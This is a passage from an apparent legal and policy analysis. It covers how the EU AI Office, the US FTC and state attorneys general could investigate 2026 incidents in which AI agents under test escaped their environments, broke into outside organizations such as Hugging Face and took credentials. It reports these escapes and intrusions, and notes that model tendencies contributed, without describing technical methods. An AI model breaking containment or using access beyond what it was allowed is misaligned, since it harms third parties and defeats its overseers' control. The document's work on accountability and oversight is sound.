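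A reporting rule could require AI developers to report within days whenever a model enters an outside system without authorization, regardless of the damage, and to submit a periodic summary of failed escapes and other near misses. Officials could use the summary to see whether a particular safeguard kept failing, without having to read each log. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an attempt, and developers that used a broader definition would look worse because they would report more attempts.

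A wider duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches its run records thoroughly takes on more obligations, and more bad publicity, than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only while gathering records for METR. Under any of the laws above, a developer that had never looked would have had nothing to report, so a near-miss rule would also need to require monitoring.

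## The European Commission's powers and whether they reach models in testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, test the models and ask for changes. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. It therefore no longer has to wait for incident reports, which cover only what a developer has found and chosen to pass on. However, the AI Act exempts most of the research and testing that a developer does before it releases a model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that this left enforcement unclear in the case of the breach.

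### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any model that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion is permanent but narrow. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and a company that trains models to sell them mostly does product-oriented research. OpenAI could try to bring an internal research model under Article 2(6), but it would have to show that the model served no commercial purpose.

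Article 2(8) is more useful to a developer because it excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions."

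Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing out of the Act's reach. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the same view among specialists. Other provisions support this view. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and under recital 97 a provider's duties should apply once its models are on the market. A cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model is clearly testing.

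The Act defines real-world testing narrowly, so the exception for it probably doesn't answer the lawyers. The term means temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data. A hospital that tried out a diagnostic program on its patients would be doing this. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a closed environment, and it wasn't trying to collect data about how they behaved on Hugging Face's servers. The definition also concerns AI systems, meaning applications such as chatbots, which the Act treats separately from the models inside them.

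Anthropic's three intrusions come closer to the definition, because the test environment was open to the internet and Anthropic was in one sense testing in real-world conditions without knowing it. But the definition depends on the tester's purpose, and Anthropic did not intend to test its models on real organizations.

### Arguments that the Act still applies

A Commission official disagrees with the lawyers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

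This reading fits the purpose of the exclusion. Legislators could leave closed testing alone because it affects nobody outside the company, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is running code on someone else's servers. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions narrowly. But nothing in Article 2 brings a test back under the Act because of its effects. The nearest provision, Article 2(1)(c), covers companies outside the EU when somebody in the EU uses the output of their AI system. It applies to systems, not models, and it would be odd to describe Hugging Face as using the output of an attack on itself.

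The Commission has a better argument if it relies on the developer's continuing duties rather than the escape. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer models in the EU. For each model that carries systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. Under Recital 114, providers should take suitable measures throughout the model's life cycle. Under Recital 115, the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". These references to development would serve little purpose if the duties did not cover anything that happened during it.

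The Commission's guidelines for model providers, published in July 2025, take the same approach. They treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. They count everything the provider later builds on that run as part of the same model, whether before or after release. A developer testing a new version of a product it already sells would therefore still be working on a model that is on the market. The Code of Practice also covers development before release, although signing a voluntary code doesn't extend the scope of the Act.

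A developer's lawyer could reply that these provisions concern what the developer must have done by the day of release. The European Commission wrote in July that the Act requires advanced models to be evaluated before they go on the EU market, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a duty to evaluate a model before selling it may be only a condition of sale. If so, a developer that skipped the evaluation would break the law only when it released the model, and would not break it at all if it never did.

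OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, so it matters whether the Act covers models that never reach the public. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, starts from that finding and argues that the Act may cover such models, so companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it out of scope. Andrš is also concerned with AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since developers would often do that work with models they use only internally.

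Recital 97 partly supports this view. It exempts developers from their duties when they use their own models for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The guidelines go further and count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

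Whether this covers OpenAI's research model depends on facts that OpenAI holds. The Commission could call the model essential to a product if OpenAI's engineers were also using it to write code for ChatGPT, but that argument would be much harder to make if the model was only being tested. The condition about people's rights might help the Commission, because the agents took credentials, but an attack that nobody at OpenAI intended is hard to describe as an internal process.

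### Which reading the text supports

The lawyers have the better reading on the narrow question of whether the Act governs a test of an unreleased model. The wording of Article 2(8) is clear, and it doesn't include the official's criteria of leaving the environment and affecting the market. The EU's Court of Justice has held repeatedly that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts.

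But the Commission can ask about the incidents without winning that argument. A provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market has to manage the risks of developing it, and repeated escapes are evidence of how well the provider does so. The AI Office can reasonably ask OpenAI how it contains its models in testing to judge whether OpenAI is meeting its duties for the models it sells. This basis is weaker where the escaped model has no connection with any product. An inquiry on this basis would also be closer to an audit than to an investigation.

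If a developer took the dispute to court, the judges would have to decide several things:

- Does an accidental escape count as testing in real-world conditions, even though the definition refers to AI systems and to the tester's purpose?
- Was the model already on the market on the day of the test? Anthropic's intrusions involved three models, and Article 2(8) would not protect the testing of any that the company was already offering in the EU.
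- Is an unreleased version legally the same model as the released one? Under the guidelines this depends on whether both came from the same pre-training run, which outsiders usually cannot tell.
- Can internal use amount to placing a model on the market, as the guidelines maintain, when the Act defines that term as supplying the model in the EU?

The EU's courts may not have to decide these questions soon. A company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision that binds it, but ordinarily not a letter without binding effect. As long as the Commission sends such letters and developers answer them, there is no binding decision for a company to challenge.

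### Requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents that a provider must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider.

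The phrase "any additional information" is wide enough to cover run records and internal messages, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. It could ask OpenAI who approved restarting the cyber tests, a question OpenAI's report left open. But the company would search its own files and write its own answer. Article 91 gives the Commission no power to question the staff concerned and no express power to order a company to preserve its records, which matters when a request arrives months after the event.

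The Commission has stronger powers over AI systems. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises and interview people in cases within its exclusive competence. Those cases include AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which might cover an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. But the exclusion for testing covers systems as well as models, and an agent that OpenAI runs only in its own tests is not obviously on the EU market or in service there. So the Commission would have to win much the same argument about scope before it could use these powers.

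It is also unclear whether companies had to answer the first requests. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same two levels for AI systems. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission also makes this distinction in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in October the public did not know which form the letters to them had taken.

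For models, though, Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, without distinguishing between simple requests and formal decisions. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said before August that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory when the powers took effect. A developer that ignored a simple request would therefore risk a fine. The Commission would probably still issue a formal decision first, because a fine for ignoring a simple request would be easy to challenge.

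### Evaluations and corrective measures

If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it has no complaint about the provider's answers. The Commission may request access through an API (the connection through which software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

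This could produce much better evidence than letters. Anthropic overturned its own explanation of its intrusions by resampling from its run records. An outsider could repeat those experiments with the run records and the model. The Commission can request the records under Article 91 and access to the model under Article 92, so experts it chose could check a developer's account of why its model misbehaved.

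The Commission would need access to the version that misbehaved, with its safeguards set as they were during the test. If that version was an unreleased research prototype, the developer could object that it is not a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act's definition. The Commission could more easily get an evaluation of the public product, but that might miss the behaviour because the public product has filters that OpenAI had switched off for its cyber tests.

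Until August the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill for any access. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. In its July plan on AI and cybersecurity, the Commission promised to help build EU capacity to evaluate models. At that point the work would have fallen to a small staff. Agence Europe reports 40 people working on AI safety out of 140 in the AI Office.

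Under Article 93, after looking into a model, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. The provider may offer commitments, and if the Commission makes them binding, the matter ends without a finding of guilt.

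Withdrawal from the market is the harshest of these measures, but it would have no effect on a model that was never released, such as OpenAI's research model. Measures that reduce risk, such as sealing test environments properly or halting a test after an escape, would be more useful. The Commission would have to connect them to a risk at EU level, which might be easier for a developer whose agents had repeatedly reached outside systems than for one with a single accident.

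### Fines

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of four things: breaks the Act's rules for models; fails to comply with a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly; refuses access for an evaluation; or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

If *T* is the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, in euros, the maximum fine is the larger of 0.03 × *T* and 15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

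0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million would still face a maximum of €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The calculation uses the preceding year's turnover, so if the larger developer's turnover tripled to €60 billion, the maximum would rise to €1.8 billion for a fine that the Commission imposed the following year. These are maximums, and the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Even a fine of €60 million, a tenth of the €600 million maximum, would be far more than California's maximum of $1 million.

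A fine for the incidents themselves would face an objection about timing. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms, and the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic intrusions had all ended by then. EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July, and the Commission would reply that poor risk management is a continuing breach that lasted into August.

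A misleading answer to a request in August or November would raise no such difficulty, and it wouldn't matter much which model had escaped, as long as the Commission had been entitled to ask the question. For the incidents of 2026, the Commission's power to fine is therefore most useful for getting truthful answers. That helps an investigation because a developer that voluntarily publishes an incident report risks no fine under Article 101 merely for leaving something out.

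### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office can also call on outside experts through the Scientific Panel, an advisory body under Article 68 of the Act. The European Commission lists 60 members, whom it appointed in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than three members. Most work in universities, while others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher, and Herbosch, the critic of the Act's reporting duty.

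The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if all 60 members took part. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. It may also classify the model as carrying systemic risk, which brings further duties for the provider.

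An alert doesn't compel the Commission to act. It is mainly useful in an investigation because it gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate a model for systemic risk without first finding the provider's answers inadequate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, with the support of only a third of its members, or 20 people. A minority of the panel could therefore seek the run records of a particular incident, although the Commission would still decide whether to send the request.

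The members are more independent of the developers than an examiner hired by a developer. The Commission appoints them and publishes their declarations of interest. But they don't control what is published. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. A member who read OpenAI's answers and found them unconvincing could tell the AI Office but not the public.

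### What the Commission has asked

The Commission sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits that report.

Many of the recipients had nothing to do with the incidents. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright. The other covered safety and security.

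Sources disagree on whether the security requests were about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them as part of an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin, relaying the same report, adds that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Virkkunen described the requests more broadly in her speeches. In her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, which Constantin quotes, she said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered three topics, the first of which was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used",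 and named no company.

The August requests were therefore general questions about how developers work. The July break-ins very likely explain the question about containment, but a developer whose models had never escaped would have had to answer it too. Virkkunen described the requests in similarly general terms when she spoke to four journalists in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the first requests had asked what the companies had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. The companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

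The Commission turned to the incidents at the panel meeting of 9 October, which it convened specially to discuss models escaping control, how far people can monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that evaluate models. It also reports that the agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites. If the agents did attack European websites, the Commission has a more direct reason to act than the effect on Hugging Face.

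On 6 November, 109 days after OpenAI realized that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. The European Commission's 25 November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, summarizes the questions. The companies had to account for every instance in which their models had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The scientific panel had contributed some of the questions.

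Virkkunen explained the reason for them in Lisbon. Companies had sent the Commission incident reports, she said, but these did not show how many incidents there had been or which had taken place in Europe. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Anthropic had much the same problem when its first search of its records missed an intrusion. A request for *all* breaches of containment goes further than the reporting duty and could cover near misses.

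OpenAI could answer the Commission's questions truthfully and still omit incidents that its own search has not found. To check for such omissions, the AI Office would have to ask how the company searched, which records it covered and what it counted as a breach, and then check a sample of the run records itself. The Commission's summary of the questions doesn't mention the run records or the search methods.

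Several accounts, including those of Fischer and Presta and Punto Informatico, say that the Commission has opened an investigation. But Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with requests for information and can also open investigations. It was clearly inquiring into the incidents by then, but by her account it had not taken the more formal step of opening an investigation. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

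The AI Board discussed recent AI incidents on 18 November. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention such a consultation. Five days later, the AI Office briefed the Scientific Panel on its first enforcement actions, and the panel discussed what to work on in areas such as cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's notice of that meeting does not mention a qualified alert.

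Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, as Uuk reports. He has a point about speed, since the AI Office could have asked about Hugging Face by name in August. But it had held its powers for only three weeks at that point, and a general request gave the developers little reason to contest the scope of the Act. If OpenAI answers the more specific questions of 6 November in full, it will have accepted in practice that the Commission may ask about models in testing. If it withholds the runs that involved its internal-only model, the Commission will have to issue a formal decision, which OpenAI could challenge in court, or drop the point.

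## The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

No American agency has powers over AI models like those of the EU's AI Office. The 2026 incidents were instead investigated at the federal level by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, mostly in cases such as false advertising, hidden fees and careless handling of personal data. According to Reuters, as cited in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), this was the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control. State attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, have gone further and sued.

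The FTC can investigate a failed test because its main statute is broad. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It does not mention any technology and has no exemption for research or testing, so the FTC avoids the dispute over scope that the European Commission faces. But the FTC has to show that a developer misled or harmed consumers, and the direct victim of the July break-in was a company.

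### Deception

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

To apply this to a testing incident, the FTC would compare what the developer told the public about its tests with what it did. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the FTC might argue such a case. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed supports the second allegation.

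The first allegation is easier for OpenAI to contest. Courts treat a general promise to take safety seriously as too vague to be deceptive, and few ChatGPT subscribers read technical documents about how a developer tests unreleased models. The law presumes that an express claim is material, but OpenAI could reply that its customers choose a chatbot for its answers and its price.

Promises about customers' data would be a better basis for a case. California alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If those systems held customers' data, failing to contain the agents would bear directly on what OpenAI had told customers about protecting it. The FTC could check this because it has asked for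 the developers' privacy policies and incident records.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company never said anything false. Under Section 5(n), the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

**Substantial injury.** Hugging Face had to spend money investigating the attack and replacing stolen credentials, and the FTC can also add up small harms to many people. But the known harm to individuals is slight, so the FTC would probably rely on the words "likely to cause" and argue that letting agents with these abilities escape puts many people at risk.

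The FTC Act does not define "consumer", and courts have allowed the term to include businesses. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal judge let the FTC sue on behalf of small businesses and religious organizations that had leased telephone equipment. Those organizations were customers, though, while Hugging Face bought nothing from OpenAI in the dealings that led to the attack. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) helps the FTC more because the victims had never dealt with the defendant. Neovi's website created cheques without properly verifying that the user owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. A federal appeals court held Neovi responsible for the harm to the account holders.

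So a victim doesn't have to be the defendant's customer, and a business can count as a consumer. No well-known decision applies both points to a technology company hacked by another company's software. The FTC could avoid this problem by basing its case on Hugging Face users whose credentials or code the agents might have reached.

The FTC has a good case on **reasonable avoidance**. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running the test and could not opt out of it. The agents also reached its servers through a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI could object that stronger defences would have stopped the agents, but the FTC would answer that few companies can defend themselves against an unknown flaw.

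**Benefits.** The safety value of cybersecurity tests could outweigh considerable harm. But the FTC could limit its challenge to testing in an environment that agents had already escaped from. The only benefit to weigh would then be what OpenAI gained by not containing the agents better.

The comparison can be simplified to a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a series of tests harms outsiders, *q* the lower probability with better containment, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the better containment, including any delay. The better containment is worth its cost if:

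(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

As an invented example, suppose better containment cuts the probability of a break-in from 10% to 1%, and a break-in does $20 million of damage. The expected saving is 0.09 × $20 million = $1.8 million, far more than the cost of containment if that is $500,000. Nobody outside OpenAI has real figures for the probability of a break-in (*p*) or the cost of containment (*C*). An investigator could get evidence of both by asking what staff thought the risk was before they restarted the tests on 7 July, and what another week's pause would have cost.

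### What the data-security cases allow

The FTC has used Section 5 for two decades against companies that let intruders take customers' data. Congress has never passed a general data-security statute for it to enforce, and two companies challenged the agency's authority in court.

The first was the hotel group Wyndham, whose computers were hacked three times in 2008 and 2009. The hackers stole the payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that poor cybersecurity was not an unfair practice and that the FTC had never told companies what standard to meet. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments and let the case proceed. It held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when a criminal directly causes that harm. It added that Wyndham had notice, at least after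 the second attack, that a court might find its security inadequate.

Both points apply more strongly to OpenAI. OpenAI can't blame an outside criminal, because the intruder was its own software, and it had signs of trouble from 8 May. But the court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, because Wyndham settled before trial.

LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. A file with personal information on about 9,300 people had been reachable through a file-sharing program on one of its computers, though the FTC could not show that anyone had misused it. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out the order because it required the company to overhaul its security without specifying what it had to do or stop doing, so a judge could not tell whether LabMD had obeyed.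 The court assumed, without deciding, that the company's carelessness had been unfair. Two years earlier, when it suspended the order, the court had also doubted that a low-probability harm was "likely".

That doubt matters for near misses, because an escape that harms nobody is an unfair practice only if it was likely to cause harm. A developer with dozens of harmless escapes would cite them as evidence that harm was unlikely. The FTC's best answer would be that agents that keep escaping will eventually reach something valuable, as they did in July.

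Under *LabMD*, an FTC order requiring a developer to test models safely would be too vague. The order would have to specify, for example, which servers a test environment may contact, how long the developer must keep run records, and which tests must stop after an escape. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and rules that detailed could be out of date within two years.

### From a demand to an order

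An FTC inquiry is usually confidential at the start. Once the commissioners approve it, the FTC can issue *civil investigative demands*, which compel a company or person to supply documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. The FTC can send them to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including organizations it could not sue. The demands normally include an instruction to stop routine deletion of documents, which protects run records.

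A recipient first has to discuss its objections with the FTC's staff. It can then petition the FTC to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If the demand arrived on 14 October 2026, the petition would be due by 3 November unless the FTC extended the deadline. The FTC decides these petitions itself, publishes them and rarely grants them, so most companies negotiate instead. If a company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The judge considers whether the inquiry is within the FTC's authority, the material is relevant and the burden is reasonable.

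FTC lawyers can question an engineer or executive under oath, with a transcript, which is an advantage over the European Commission's powers under Article 91. They could ask who approved the restart on 7 July, what that person had read by then and who objected, and compare the answers with internal messages. But a civil investigative demand is a poor way to find out why a model behaved as it did, because that takes experiments on the model itself. The FTC has no express power to make a developer give outside experts the access they need to run them.

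The FTC can end an inquiry by closing it, settling or suing. It may close an inquiry without explanation, and the evidence it gathered stays exempt from public-records requests. In a settlement, the company usually accepts a *consent order*, which binds it for years, without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes its complaint, which alleges violations, and the order, which sets out remedies, but these seldom give a full account of events.

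Consent orders in data-security cases commonly require an outside assessor to examine the company's safeguards every two years. The company chooses and pays the assessor, although the FTC now reserves the right to approve the choice. After *LabMD*, the FTC made its orders more specific and required assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions. It had reason to want better assessments. The accounting firm PwC, working under a 2012 order, had found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

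### When the FTC can obtain money

The FTC generally cannot obtain a fine for a first violation of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of using ordinary federal lawsuits to recover money for consumers. The FTC's other ways of obtaining money have conditions that the 2026 incidents mostly do not meet.

| Route | What the FTC can obtain | Use against a developer over the 2026 incidents |
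|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuit for a first violation of Section 5 | A court order to stop or change the practice, but no money | Available |
| Knowing violation of an FTC rule | Penalties of just over $50,000 per violation, and refunds | No rule covers the testing of AI models |
| Violation of an earlier FTC order | Penalties of just over $50,000 per violation | Only for conduct after the order takes effect |
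| Lawsuit after a final order from the FTC's own in-house proceedings | Refunds and damages for consumers, if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Possible in theory, but slow |

The last route may be closing. The Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, declared himself "well and fully done" with in-house proceedings over companies' conduct and wants to bring cases in federal court. An appeals court had already ruled in March, in a case about the software company Intuit, that claims of deceptive advertising belong in federal court. Ferguson reasonably objects to an agency judging its own cases, but under *AMG* the FTC can't recover money in federal court for a first violation.

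A developer could agree to pay in a settlement, but it has little reason to offer much. Penalties become a serious threat once an order is in place. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its 2012 order.

### The 2026 inquiry

An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, after the New York Post reported it. The Indian Express reports that the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July, and that it is examining broadly whether AI companies have hurt consumers. Probable subjects include possible harm from escaped agents, any misuse of personal data, and any misleading claims about what products can do.

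On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC asked both companies for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that each demand was more than 50 pages long. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

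Because the demands are so broad, the inquiry could end without establishing what happened in July. The FTC might find its best evidence in the companies' advertising or privacy policies and negotiate an order about those. It has investigated OpenAI before, sending the company a 20-page letter in 2023 about its security practices, handling of personal data and model development, but no known enforcement action followed.

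Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. The FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations later, and METR is the obvious recipient. METR's notes on the two companies' incidents could help the FTC compare what the companies say now with what they told METR in August. But employees who speak to METR in confidence might say less if they expect the FTC to demand a record of the conversation.

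On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), a spokesperson told Axios that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received such demands too. The news came on the day Anthropic was presenting its planned stock-market listing to investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Infobae reports that as of 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no dates for the testimony.

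### Ferguson's view of liability and his two jobs

Ferguson wants developers to answer for what their agents do. At a Reuters event in September, he said he avoided "anthropomorphizing" these tools. He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Infobae, he also said reviews of the logs showed systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own.

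This is sensible as a view of liability. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the test environment, so it should be held responsible even when its software does something unexpected. California makes the same argument when it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI.

Ferguson's view is too simple as an account of what happened. OpenAI instructed its agents to break into test targets, but there is no known instruction to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's experiments suggest that its models' own tendencies contributed to its intrusions. The FTC may be able to hold a developer liable without understanding those tendencies, but preventing further intrusions requires understanding them. Ferguson also expressed this view before his agency had sent the demands that would let it examine the evidence.

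In October, Ferguson took a second job as one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that ordered developers to report incidents at once. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff, and that its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in the technology. Ferguson is therefore helping to promote an industry that his agency is investigating. A developer that reports an incident to the Force has to consider that Ferguson could use the information to sue it.

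The law once gave the FTC some protection against White House pressure by allowing a president to remove commissioners only for cause. President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners anyway in March 2025. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection. The FTC still has several members with staggered terms, and the law still limits how many may belong to one party, but the president can now dismiss any of them at will.

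According to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said people should take reports of the administration's investigations "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson himself says the president decides what the agency does. Khan is a political opponent, but Ferguson has indeed defended the president's power to remove commissioners as necessary for democratic accountability.

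Anthropic predicted in its stock-market filing that it would remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin so far, because OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length on the same day, and people at other companies also have to testify.

The FTC is far more independent of the developers than any examiner they hire, but it depends on a president who wants the industry to grow and has quarrels and friendships within it. A judge can reject an unjustified case or an abusive demand, but nobody can make the FTC sue a company it has decided to leave alone.

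### The states' suits

State attorneys general do not answer to the president. Every state has its own law against deceptive or unfair business practices, and most attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they sue, much as the FTC can. Many of these laws allow penalties for a first violation.

After the July break-in, a coalition of attorneys general pressed OpenAI to be transparent about the attack. The Iowa Attorney General announced that the coalition believed OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to its members' states.

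Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each state filed its own complaint in its own courts, though some reports, including Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, describe a single suit. Florida had already sued in June. Texas followed on 23 October, as Brewer's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (2026) reports, and California on 16 November, bringing the total to at least eleven states.

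The October suits are mainly about ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states cite the cybersecurity incidents as further evidence of how OpenAI manages risk. The courts could therefore decide most of the claims without examining any run records.

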